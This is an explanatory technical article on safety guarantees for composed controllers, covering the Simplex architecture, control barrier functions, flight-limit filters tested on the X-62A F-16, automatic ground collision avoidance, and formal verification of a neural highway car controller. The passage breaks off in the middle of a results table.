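# Safety guarantees for composed controllers in open, changing environments

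## What a composed controller guarantees, and what makes an environment open

A composed controller is a control system built from several components, at least one of them verified, meaning that engineers have shown by proof or exhaustive analysis that it meets its specification. Usually, simpler verified components monitor a capable component that has not been proved safe, such as a neural network trained to drive, and can limit or replace its commands. Engineers have applied this design to aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and robot arms. Checking a machine's actions while it operates and correcting the unsafe ones is called runtime assurance.

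Testing alone cannot provide the confidence that safety-critical machines need. An airliner's systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that showing this by observation would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Aircraft makers gain that confidence with far less testing because they understand the critical software well enough to argue that it contains no faults. They could not do this with machine-learned components, whose inner workings are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust such components as little as possible and guard them with simpler ones.

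A proof about the simpler parts applies only to the machine, sensors and surroundings as the designers described them, so its value depends on how long that description stays true.

### The Simplex architecture

The basic design, the Simplex architecture, came out of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. It was not designed for machine learning, but to let factories and defence systems upgrade software without stopping. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never installed a better process developed by its own researchers, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change it had halted production. The standard protection of the time, running identical software on several computers and taking a majority vote,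 did not help, because the vote would discard an improvement installed on a minority of the computers, while a bug installed on a majority would take the system down. Under Simplex, the new software runs the plant while a trusted controller stands by. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep balancing, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software as it ran and insert any bugs they liked, which could improve control but not make it worse.

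Current versions have an advanced controller (the capable, unproved part), a backup controller (simple and verified) and a monitor that switches between them. In each control cycle:

1. The advanced controller reads the state of the system, such as position and speed, and proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine to compute the state that this action would produce.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the monitor lets the action through.
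4. If it could not, the monitor discards the action and the backup controller takes over.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the backup controller can keep the system safe from its current state. Step 3 allows only actions that lead to another such state, and step 4 hands over control while recovery is still possible. The system therefore always stays in states from which the backup controller can keep it safe, whatever the advanced controller proposes. The argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so that controller can be a neural network, a human pilot or a program full of errors.

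Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange items but not add or delete any, checks that the result is in order, and falls back on the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. Such a clean check is rarely possible for physical machines, since there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is right. Sha therefore checks only whether the resulting state stays within the range the simple controller can stabilise. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, its secondary one is derived from the 747's control laws, and the aircraft should stay inside the envelope those older laws can handle.

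Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because a state can satisfy every limit now and still be unrecoverable, so the monitor needs to know which states are recoverable. One common switching rule, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), shrinks the recoverable region by a margin and hands over to the backup controller as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. The margin is calculated from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of one time step. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of finding the recoverable region. Engineers can compute it in advance, but this becomes intractable for complex machines and tends to give a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and accept the proposed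 action only if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere already known to be safe, such as a standstill. Simulation copes better with complex machines, but errors in the model distort the result more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. Finding the region remains a problem, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how well designers can characterise it constrains the whole switching logic. If the backup controller is weak, or its recoverable region is poorly mapped, the monitor intervenes early and often.

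The induction also needs the monitor and the backup controller to run on time in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the backup, the guarantee no longer holds. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* by splitting one chip into two isolated halves. The neural controller runs under Linux in one half, while sensing, actuation, the monitor and the backup controller run in the other. In tests on a pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented the faults that the neural network would otherwise have caused.

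### Invariant sets and safety filters

A system that has not crashed is not necessarily safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. A proof of safety therefore requires an invariant set, a set of states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once inside.

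For a car approaching a wall, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the car's maximum deceleration. The car can stop in time exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, so the set consists of the states that satisfy this inequality. Under full braking, each metre travelled reduces both sides by 2*a*, so a car that satisfies the inequality keeps satisfying it until it stops. The set depends on the brakes as well as the road. If *a* is halved, some states that were inside the set fall outside it.

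A safety filter uses the same kind of set as a switch, but changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system inside it. If the planner proposes braking at 1 m/s² and staying in the set requires 3, the filter sends 3, where a plain Simplex switch might apply the brakes in full. In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Designers often define the permitted actions with a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the set.

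### Guarantees as contracts

An assume-guarantee contract has the form "if the assumptions A hold, the component ensures G". For an emergency brake, A might be that the brakes decelerate the car at 8 m/s², that they respond within half a second, and that the obstacle is stationary and at the distance the sensor reports. G is that the car stops before reaching the obstacle. If A is false, the contract guarantees nothing, so the car can hit the obstacle without violating the contract.

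Contracts let proofs about individual components be combined into a proof about the whole system. If component 1 ensures property *q* whenever *p* holds, and component 2 ensures *p*, then together they ensure *q*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) applies this rule to a small rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the rover's mission planner sends it back to the last charging station. This is safe only if the remaining charge is enough for the drive back, which the planner cannot ensure. The navigation component guarantees that returning will use no more energy than the rover has used since it left the station. The planner's switching threshold follows from this guarantee. If the rover has used 30 units, it must turn back before its charge falls below 30 plus twice the most it could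 use in one more decision period, once for the drive out and once for the drive back.

Only navigation's backup controller meets the energy guarantee; its advanced controller might take a longer route. So when the planner switches to its backup, navigation has to switch in the same step. Otherwise the rover could be stranded, even though each component behaves well alone. Phan and colleagues therefore reject the simpler approach of giving each component its own independent Simplex.

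Contracts can also be circular. If each of two components is required to behave correctly only when the other does, both can fail together without either breaking its contract. Phan and colleagues avoid this with a rule that lets only one of the two contracts depend on the other component's behavior.

Even when engineers carefully match the contracts inside a machine, some assumptions remain that no component can guarantee. The rover's second proven property, for example, is that it never hits a *stationary* obstacle, but no part of the rover can ensure that obstacles stay still. These assumptions become part of the whole system's contract, and only evidence about the world can support them, such as measurements, records, or restrictions on who may enter. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, identifying them is often the hardest and most error-prone part of building a system.

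### Safe parts that are unsafe together

Two filters can each be provably safe and still leave a machine with no action that both allow. For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m beyond the point where its brakes take hold. One filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s² so that the car stops before the obstacle. A second filter permits at most 2 m/s² so that a lorry following close behind does not hit the car, and no braking level satisfies both.

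*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) defines constraints as compatible in a given state when a single input satisfies all of them, and uses a simple algebraic test. If *u* is the braking, the filters require *u* − 4 ≥ 0 and 2 − *u* ≥ 0. Adding these cancels *u* and leaves −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no amount of braking satisfies both. In general, no input satisfies all the constraints if some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, cancels the input and leaves a negative number.

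Cohen and colleagues observe that most published results treat one constraint at a time. Their theorem covers upper and lower limits on several outputs at once, provided the controls can move each output independently, but it leaves out actuator limits, which real brakes have. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) includes actuator limits. It lets engineers design each constraint separately if they assume less control authority than the machine has, but notes that some states may still have no acceptable action. *SafeSpace* (2026) adds auxiliary variables that keep the combined problem solvable, and tests the method on spacecraft with very weak thrusters.

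This problem arises in aviation. The US Air Force has one system, Auto GCAS, that pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground, and another that steers it away from other aircraft. Near the ground, the two can conflict because the best way to avoid a mid-air collision may be to dive. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that rules out any escape manoeuvre that would fly the aircraft into the ground, but it greatly increases cost and development time. The cheaper option keeps the systems separate and responds to the most urgent threat first, but avoiding the ground may then take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace.

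Two invariant sets can overlap in a region that is not itself invariant, because the action that keeps the car in one set takes it out of the other. Proving the whole system safe requires finding a smaller set in which one action always keeps the car in both, and showing that the controller keeps the car there. To do so, the controller has to act earlier, for instance by slowing gradually well before the gap ahead closes.

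### Semi-closed, quasi-stationary and open environments

How far a contract's assumptions about the environment can be relied on depends on where the controller operates. Three terms are useful for describing these environments, but they are not standard classes, and no regulation or textbook defines sharp boundaries between them.

A semi-closed environment restricts access, so designers can list nearly everything that may happen. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated AI to perceive other traffic. In a quasi-stationary environment, behaviour changes slowly enough for people to check the model and update it before it becomes wrong. A quarry road that wears down over months is an example, if the operator measures the trucks' braking on it every morning. In an open environment, objects, agents or events that designers didn't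 list can appear, and behaviour can change without warning. A city street is the standard example.

Openness and change over time are separate properties. A fenced test track with only one car on it is closed, but it can ice over in twenty minutes. A busy junction is open because a driver may encounter something there that no engineer listed, even if its accident figures stay nearly the same from year to year.

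The distinction matters because a mathematical guarantee covers only the behaviour included in its model. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) separates models in which each action has one outcome from non-deterministic models, in which any outcome from a set may occur, and from stochastic models, which attach a probability to each outcome. A safety guarantee over a non-deterministic model holds for every outcome the model lists, however unlikely, but does not extend to outcomes it omits. If the model lets a cyclist ride in any direction at up to 10 m/s, the guarantee covers even erratic riding within that speed, but it does not cover a mattress falling off a van. A stochastic model has the same limit, since it cannot give a probability to an event it does not contain.

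Designers can also make safety easier to guarantee by promising less. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a drone as safe if it stays inside a set block of airspace, a condition that ordinary navigation equipment can check and enforce without machine learning. The guarantee is reliable because it is narrow, and it does not cover what happens if a helicopter enters the same block.

### When an assumption fails

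A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes respond after 0.5 s and then slow it at 8 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m while braking, for a total of 35 m. A monitor built on these figures leaves the advanced controller in charge until an obstacle is 35 m away, then switches to braking.

If the true braking is 3 m/s², the car needs 10 + 20² / (2 × 3), or about 77 m, to stop. At the 35 m mark it has been braking for 25 m, and its speed is √(400 − 2 × 3 × 25), or about 16 m/s. It hits the obstacle with more than 60 per cent of its original kinetic energy.

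The monitor switched when it should have, and the backup controller braked as hard as the car allowed. Simplex protects against bad proposals from the advanced controller, but not against a false assumption that the monitor and the backup controller share. The designers could have assumed braking at 3 m/s² from the beginning, but then the car could travel no faster than about 13 m/s if it had to stop within the same 35 m. The car could instead measure its grip as it drives, but that helps only if it detects the low grip while the obstacle is still at least 77 m away.

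Assumptions fail in three ways: the machine changes, the surroundings do something that the model leaves out, or the sensors report a wrong state. Worn brakes are a change in the machine. So is an overloaded computer that takes a full second to respond, which adds 10 m to the stopping distance. (Ice would produce the same 3 m/s² as worn brakes but belongs to the surroundings, so the categories say where to look for the cause and not how bad the result will be.)

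The surroundings can also cause a collision when the car is working perfectly. Someone steps into the road 25 m ahead. The car reacts on time and brakes at the full 8 m/s², but it is still moving at about 12.6 m/s when it reaches them. If the designers assumed that nobody would appear inside the stopping distance, no contract has failed.

A wrong sensor reading can do as much damage. If the range sensor reads 10 m too long, the car starts to react at 25 m instead of 35 m and arrives at the same 12.6 m/s. This failure is harder to catch because the monitor relies on the same false state as the rest of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that safety checks against a faulty model of the world do no good. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which would be 112 m away at 20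 m/s. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, "other" or a bicycle, so it never determined where she was heading.

One partial defence is to keep a controller from acting when a system it depends on has failed. Auto GCAS does this because, with a broken inertial sensor, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This works for detectable failures, such as a dead or stale signal, but a working camera can misread a scene without any such sign. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore moves the architecture to the perception stage, where a machine-learned perception system and a safety system cooperate.

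### What runtime assurance should do about the gap

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (October 2026) address the same difficulty for machines that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models that process language and images. They argue that good architecture, testing and verification, even together, cannot ensure that a deployed system encounters only situations its designers anticipated. They attribute this to open environments, distribution shift (a difference between the data a component was built or tested on and the data it receives in use), uncertain perception, incomplete models, and interactions among the parts. They consider complete verification of realistic learned systems not yet achievable.

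The proposed solution is an extended Simplex layer. The classical monitor checks whether the backup controller can recover from the next state. The extended monitor would also check whether the assumptions in each component's contract still hold, and whether the system is nearing conditions in which it failed during testing. The advanced controller stays in control only while these checks are satisfactory. As uncertainty grows, the monitor could tighten the operating limits, then block or modify individual actions, and finally hand over to the safe controller, all before anything visibly goes wrong.

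The agenda sets out a research programme and reports no experiments of its own, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. A monitor can check only what the system exposes to it, and some of the properties that matter depend on hidden physical states or on the future. If perception drops a pedestrian from the system's picture of the scene, later reasoning can be formally correct but still wrong about the street. The safe controller has a proof only "over a defined operating envelope", so the car on 3 m/s² of grip would fare no better under this scheme unless something measured the grip in time. Many of the monitor's thresholds, such as how much uncertainty is too much, would have to come from tests. Zheng and colleagues say that such a threshold is evidence, not a formal guarantee, and that distribution shift can invalidate it without making the system immediately unsafe. The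 car would then drive on as before, although the tests no longer supported the monitor's thresholds.

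## Flight-limit protection on an F-16 test aircraft

The assumptions behind a safety proof are easiest to check when they mostly concern the machine itself, as they do for flight limits. Whether an aircraft stays above a minimum altitude or inside a block of airspace depends mostly on its speed, how hard it can turn and how quickly it responds, all of which engineers can measure in flight before anyone relies on the proof. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a safety filter called Guardrails that enforces such limits. They flew it on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. To their knowledge, this was the first time a filter built on control barrier functions had flown on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

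### Control barrier functions

The designer writes each limit as a function *h* of the aircraft's state that is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side. For a minimum altitude, or floor, *h* is the height above it. The function is a control barrier function if, in every state where *h* ≥ 0, the aircraft can carry out some command that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the aircraft gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 m above the floor may descend at 100 m/s, one 100 m above it may descend at 10 m/s, and one at the floor may not descend at all. A controller that always satisfies the inequality never crosses the limit.

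A usable control barrier function must account for the aircraft's dive angle and how hard it can pull, as well as its height. Height alone is not enough because an aircraft 100 m above the floor and descending at 100 m/s still counts as safe, but it cannot slow its descent to 10 m/s at once. In principle, engineers can find a suitable function by solving an equation over every possible state, but the aircraft model in Guardrails has eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, measured in g). A grid with 50 values of each would have about 39 trillion points.

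### The backup-set method

Guardrails avoids this computation by testing only the state the aircraft is in. The method needs three things from the designer:

- **A constraint set**, containing every state that satisfies the limits (*h* ≥ 0), including states from which the aircraft can no longer recover.
- **A backup manoeuvre** that takes the aircraft somewhere safe.
- **A backup safe set**, a smaller set inside the constraint set that the aircraft never leaves while it follows the backup manoeuvre. A second function, *b*, is zero or positive inside this set.

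On the VISTA, the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and the backup safe set contained the states in which the aircraft had completed the turn. An aircraft flying level and directly away from a straight boundary can continue indefinitely without breaking a limit. (In a closed box it would eventually reach the opposite wall, so the manoeuvre would have to end differently, perhaps in a circle.)

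In every control cycle, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre for *T* seconds from the current state *x*. If φ(*t*, *x*) is the simulated state after *t* seconds, the safety margin is

*m*(*x*) = min{ lowest value of *h*(φ(*t*, *x*)) for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T*, *b*(φ(*T*, *x*)) }.

The margin *m*(*x*) is negative if the simulated manoeuvre breaks a limit or fails to bring the aircraft into the backup safe set by time *T*. The states with *m*(*x*) ≥ 0 form the implicit safe set, called implicit because nobody computes its boundary in advance.

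This set is invariant under the backup manoeuvre if the real aircraft follows the simulated path. Suppose *m* ≥ 0 and the aircraft flies the manoeuvre for one second. A new simulation then repeats the rest of the old one, which broke no limit, and runs for one second more. The simulated aircraft spends that extra second in the backup safe set, which lies within the limits and which the manoeuvre never leaves. The new simulation therefore breaks no limit and ends in the backup safe set, so *m* is still at least zero. The same argument holds for any length of time.

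To enforce several limits at once, the designer takes *h* to be the smallest of the individual functions. A state then counts as safe only if a single manoeuvre respects all the limits, which removes the conflict that can arise between separately designed filters.

### Sharing control with the pilot

Finding the permitted command closest to the pilot's, as conventional safety filters do, would require calculating how *m* changes with each of the eight state variables, which is slow for a model of this size. Guardrails needs only the value of *m* and mixes two commands:

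command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β*m*) for *m* ≥ 0.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses the positive constant β. When *m* is large, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. As *m* falls to zero, λ rises to one and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. At the edge of the implicit safe set, the aircraft therefore receives the command that keeps it inside. Any mixture of two commands within the control limits is also within them. However, the filter starts to interfere before it has to.

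### A worked pull-up

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 m/s, 30° below the horizontal, and the backup manoeuvre is a 5 g pull with the wings level. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, which leaves 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², to bend the flight path upward. The path is then roughly a circle with a radius of 200² / 39.2 ≈ 1,020 m. Levelling off from 30° costs 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m of height. (The pitch equation in Guardrails gives 134 m, because gravity opposes the pull slightly less while the nose is down.)

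The backup manoeuvre must therefore be in full control by 137 m above the floor. If the aircraft takes one second to respond, it descends 200 × sin 30° = 100 m in that time, so the filter must act at 237 m. With a filter that did not account for the delay and switched at 137 m, the aircraft would descend to 100 m below the floor.

No single trigger height works for every dive. In a 60° dive at the same speed, the aircraft loses about 510 m of altitude during the pull-up and another 173 m during the one-second delay.

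With blending, the pull builds up gradually. This example uses β = 0.01 per metre, ignores the delay, and assumes the pilot holds the dive, which requires 0.87 g. At 400 m above the floor, the margin *m* is 400 − 137 = 263 m and λ is 0.07, so the filter commands about 1.2 g. If the aircraft were still in the same dive at 200 m, λ would be 0.53 and the command about 3.1 g. At 137 m, the command would be the full 5 g.

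### The flight tests

The team tested Guardrails on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all fourteen planned scenarios. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The geofence in these tests was a virtual wall around restricted airspace.

| Limits enforced | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The measured load factor exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
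| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, but bounced gently near the limit |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the geofence and stayed outside the restricted airspace |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once, about 5° nose down | The filter banked the aircraft to about 60° and pulled between 1 and 3 g |
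| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The geofence and floor held, and the load factor again overshot slightly |

During the altitude test, λ never reached one, so by the blending formula the calculated margin never reached zero and the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ quickly fell and the filter stopped interfering. In the geofence test, λ stayed close to one while the pilot tried to roll towards the wall, and the aircraft kept flying alongside it. A system that simply switched to a full escape turn would have ended the run there.

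The limits also affect one another. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ. In one of the combined tests, the aircraft reached a bank angle of 75°, which requires 3.9 g in a level turn, just under the 4 g limit. At 200 m/s, the turn radius at that bank angle is about 1,090 m. A 2 g limit would restrict level turns to 60° of bank and increase the radius to about 2,350 m, so the filter would have to start the turn much farther from the geofence.

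Guardrails can also supervise an AI pilot, but none of these fourteen scenarios tested that. Having a pilot try to break the limits is a harder test than ordinary flying, but it covers only the attacks people thought of.

### Where the aircraft differed from the model

The measured load-factor overshoots were small and resulted from a false assumption in the model. The model assumes that the aircraft's load factor approaches the commanded value with a simple lag and never passes it. If that were true, capping the command at 4 g would keep the aircraft at or below 4 g. The real response is more complicated, so the aircraft briefly exceeded 4 g even though the command did not. Singletary and colleagues say that a lower cap or a more detailed model would remove the violations.

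Singletary and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the model, which is much simpler than an F-16. It treats the aircraft as a point mass that always flies where its nose points. It also leaves out changes in airspeed, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the wings need about twice the speed to produce 4 g as they need to just support the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft flies slower than that, the simulated backup turn may require more lift than the wings can produce. They suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

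The model also neglects wind. An aircraft flying directly towards a geofence at 200 m/s needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it at 60° of bank. In that time, a 20 m/s wind blowing towards the geofence would carry the aircraft about 370 m further than the simulation predicts. If the filter began that turn at the last moment, the aircraft would enter the restricted airspace unless it could bank more steeply.

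Singletary and colleagues do not discuss errors in the aircraft's estimated position and motion. In the pull-up example, an altitude reading 50 m too high would make the filter act 50 m too low, and the aircraft would descend 50 m below the floor. Such an error would have mattered little in the tests, where the floor was roughly 5 km above the desert, but would matter if the floor were the ground.

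The team defends its simple model by citing earlier work on drones and walking robots, where filters built on much cruder models kept the real machines safe. That is good evidence that the approach tolerates some model error, but it does not show how much error this aircraft can tolerate. The filter began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, which the team lists as a drawback. However, acting early leaves a margin for model error, and tuning the filter to interfere later would remove some of that margin. A filter that took control more firmly would reduce the bouncing near the altitude limits, but the team chose to leave the pilot more authority.

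Engineers can close most of these gaps before a flight by measuring the control response, checking the wind forecast and adding a margin for both. The range at Edwards Air Force Base in California was a semi-closed environment, and the geofence and altitude limits stayed fixed. The safety function did not account for other aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work.

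### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, has protected pilots in routine service since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the aircraft immediately rolls upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear. Earlier systems triggered at a set altitude, which can be too low for a fast, steep dive, so Auto GCAS calculates the time to impact instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

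Unlike Guardrails, Auto GCAS does not intervene until the last moment, and then it takes over completely. This suits its purpose because fighter pilots often fly low intentionally, and an unconscious pilot has no useful commands to blend. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student in the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out during a high-g manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to add to the pull.

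Automatic ground collision avoidance has saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to the latest count, in The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). Lockheed Martin's undated page gives the same number of F-16s, with 13 pilots aboard, and attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. The saves are strong evidence that it works in service, but checking the 98 per cent figure would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

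Auto GCAS depends on accurate navigation, a correct map and an aircraft that performs as expected. After an F-16V disappeared off Taiwan's east coast during a training mission in January 2026, lawmakers urged the air force to install the system across the fleet sooner. The air force later said a computer failure could have caused the crash, Focus Taiwan reports. If so, Auto GCAS might not have saved the aircraft, because it also needs working computers and good data.

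The pilot can also defeat the system by overriding the automatic recovery, which was always possible early in testing. In tests described by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude. In the pull-up example above, a 0.3-second pause adds only 30 m, or about 100 feet, to the altitude lost. An override in the wrong direction adds more because it also steepens the dive. The version in service still has an override, so its protection depends partly on the pilot not using it at the wrong moment.

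### The AI dogfights

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, also put machine-learning agents in control of the X-62A in December 2022, and the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That September, an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base says that the team began with defensive manoeuvres to build up flight safety. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that two human pilots stayed aboard the X-62A as a precaution, and that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second, which left the safety pilots very little time to correct a late mistake.

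The dogfights show that an AI can fly such manoeuvres with human pilots ready to take over. Edwards presents them as proof that aerospace can use non-deterministic AI safely, but 21 flights are far too few to establish a low accident rate. Engineers were also reprogramming the agents almost daily, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme, so evidence about one day's agent did not necessarily apply to the next. The protection around the agents was more constant. The Air Force Research Laboratory says teams could fly new agents within hours because of the aircraft's safety trip system, which disengages experimental software when it exceeds set limits. As in the Simplex architecture, the advanced controller can change from day to day as long as the protection around it stays the same.

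All of these systems keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, breaking its limits or leaving its airspace. Protecting it from an enemy is a separate problem. Defense One (2026) reports that in late 2025, an AI aboard the X-62A evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile without the pilot's help. Unlike a geofence, a missile turns to follow the aircraft, and a 4 g limit that keeps a pilot conscious could also rule out the turn needed to escape. The choice of targets is even further outside these systems' scope. Guardrails corrects only the roll rate and the load factor, so it would not check an order to fire on the wrong aircraft.

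## A highway controller proved safe, and its checks on the model while driving

Engineers could compare the Guardrails model with the aircraft before and after each flight. A car on a public highway drives for hours among people whose behaviour engineers haven't measured, so its software has to compare the model with reality while it drives. André Platzer's research group, first at Carnegie Mellon University and later at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has built tools for proving a controller safe in a model and for checking during operation that the model still matches reality. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies these tools to a simulated car whose speed is controlled by a neural network.

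### A safety proof in one formula

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for machines that combine software, which acts in steps, with continuous physical motion. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. People supply the main ideas of a proof, and the program checks every step.

Prebet and colleagues introduce the logic with a deliberately crude example. A car at position *p* on a line must stay on the positive side of zero. Its controller sets the velocity *v* directly and runs at least once every *T* seconds. The safety claim is

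*T* > 0 ∧ *p* > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)\*] *p* > 0.

The part before the arrow is the starting condition. "Ctrl" stands for choosing any velocity with *p* + *Tv* > 0, and "plant" for moving at that velocity for at most *T* seconds. The star means these two steps repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean what follows holds after every possible run. For example, if *p* is 10 m and *T* is 0.5 s, the controller may choose any velocity above −20 m/s.

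Because the loop can run any number of times, the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after one pass through the loop, and implies safety. Here the invariant is *T* > 0 ∧ *p* > 0. If the car moves forwards, *p* grows. If it moves backwards, the lowest position it can reach before the next decision is *p* + *Tv*, which the controller has kept above zero. The invariant therefore holds after every pass, and the guarantee covers trips of any length.

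The proof treats *T* as a symbol, so it holds for every positive reaction time. Engineers who install a slower computer can substitute the new value without redoing the proof. The proof also covers every program that chooses only permitted velocities.

### The road in the model

The highway model has two cars of length *L* on one straight lane. Neither reverses or exceeds a speed limit. The other car may switch at any moment to any acceleration within its physical limits, so the proof covers a driver who brakes as hard as possible for no reason. The controlled car makes a decision at least every *T* seconds. It can always brake at a rate of at least *b*, and the other car never brakes harder than *B*, where *B* ≥ *b*.

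When the controlled car is behind, the invariant compares the points where the two cars would stop:

*x*ₑ + *v*ₑ²/(2*b*) + *L* < *x*ₒ + *v*ₒ²/(2*B*),

where *x* is position, *v* is speed, and the subscripts e and o mark the controlled car and the other car. (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving, calculates following distances in a similar way.) Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, *b* is 5 m/s², *B* is 8 m/s² and *L* is 5 m. The controlled car needs 90 m to stop and the other about 56 m, so their positions must differ by more than 39 m. That is enough only if the controlled car brakes now. If it holds its speed for another second, it covers 30 m first and needs 69 m. If it accelerates at 5 m/s² for that second, it needs 104 m. When the distance is too short for the proposed action, the controller brakes instead.

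A second theorem covers the case in which the other car is behind, where the fallback is to accelerate. KeYmaera X checked each theorem in under 20 seconds. Neither covers a car with traffic both ahead and behind, where the two fallbacks call for opposite actions. The theorems also assume that the trip begins in a state where the fallback can still prevent a crash. On a real highway, a car that cuts in 20 m ahead during the trip can leave the fallback unable to prevent one, but the model has only one lane and so doesn't include cars cutting in.

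### The faults in two neural networks

The case study, a challenge for a 2025 conference, came with a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. Those networks' commands did not match the written specification, under which braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, a brake command only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 sped up to 15 when the network "braked". Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that could directly command the car to brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

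They then ran a verification tool over the states that satisfy the invariant, including states not seen in training, to find regions where the network chose an action that the proved controller would forbid. For each region, they simulated a drive from one representative state, first with a front car that followed an ordinary model of human driving and then with one that made an emergency stop.

| | First network | Second network |
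|---|---|---|
| Unsafe regions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time for the search | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes behind an ordinary driver | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes behind a car making an emergency stop | 3,593 | 8,713 |

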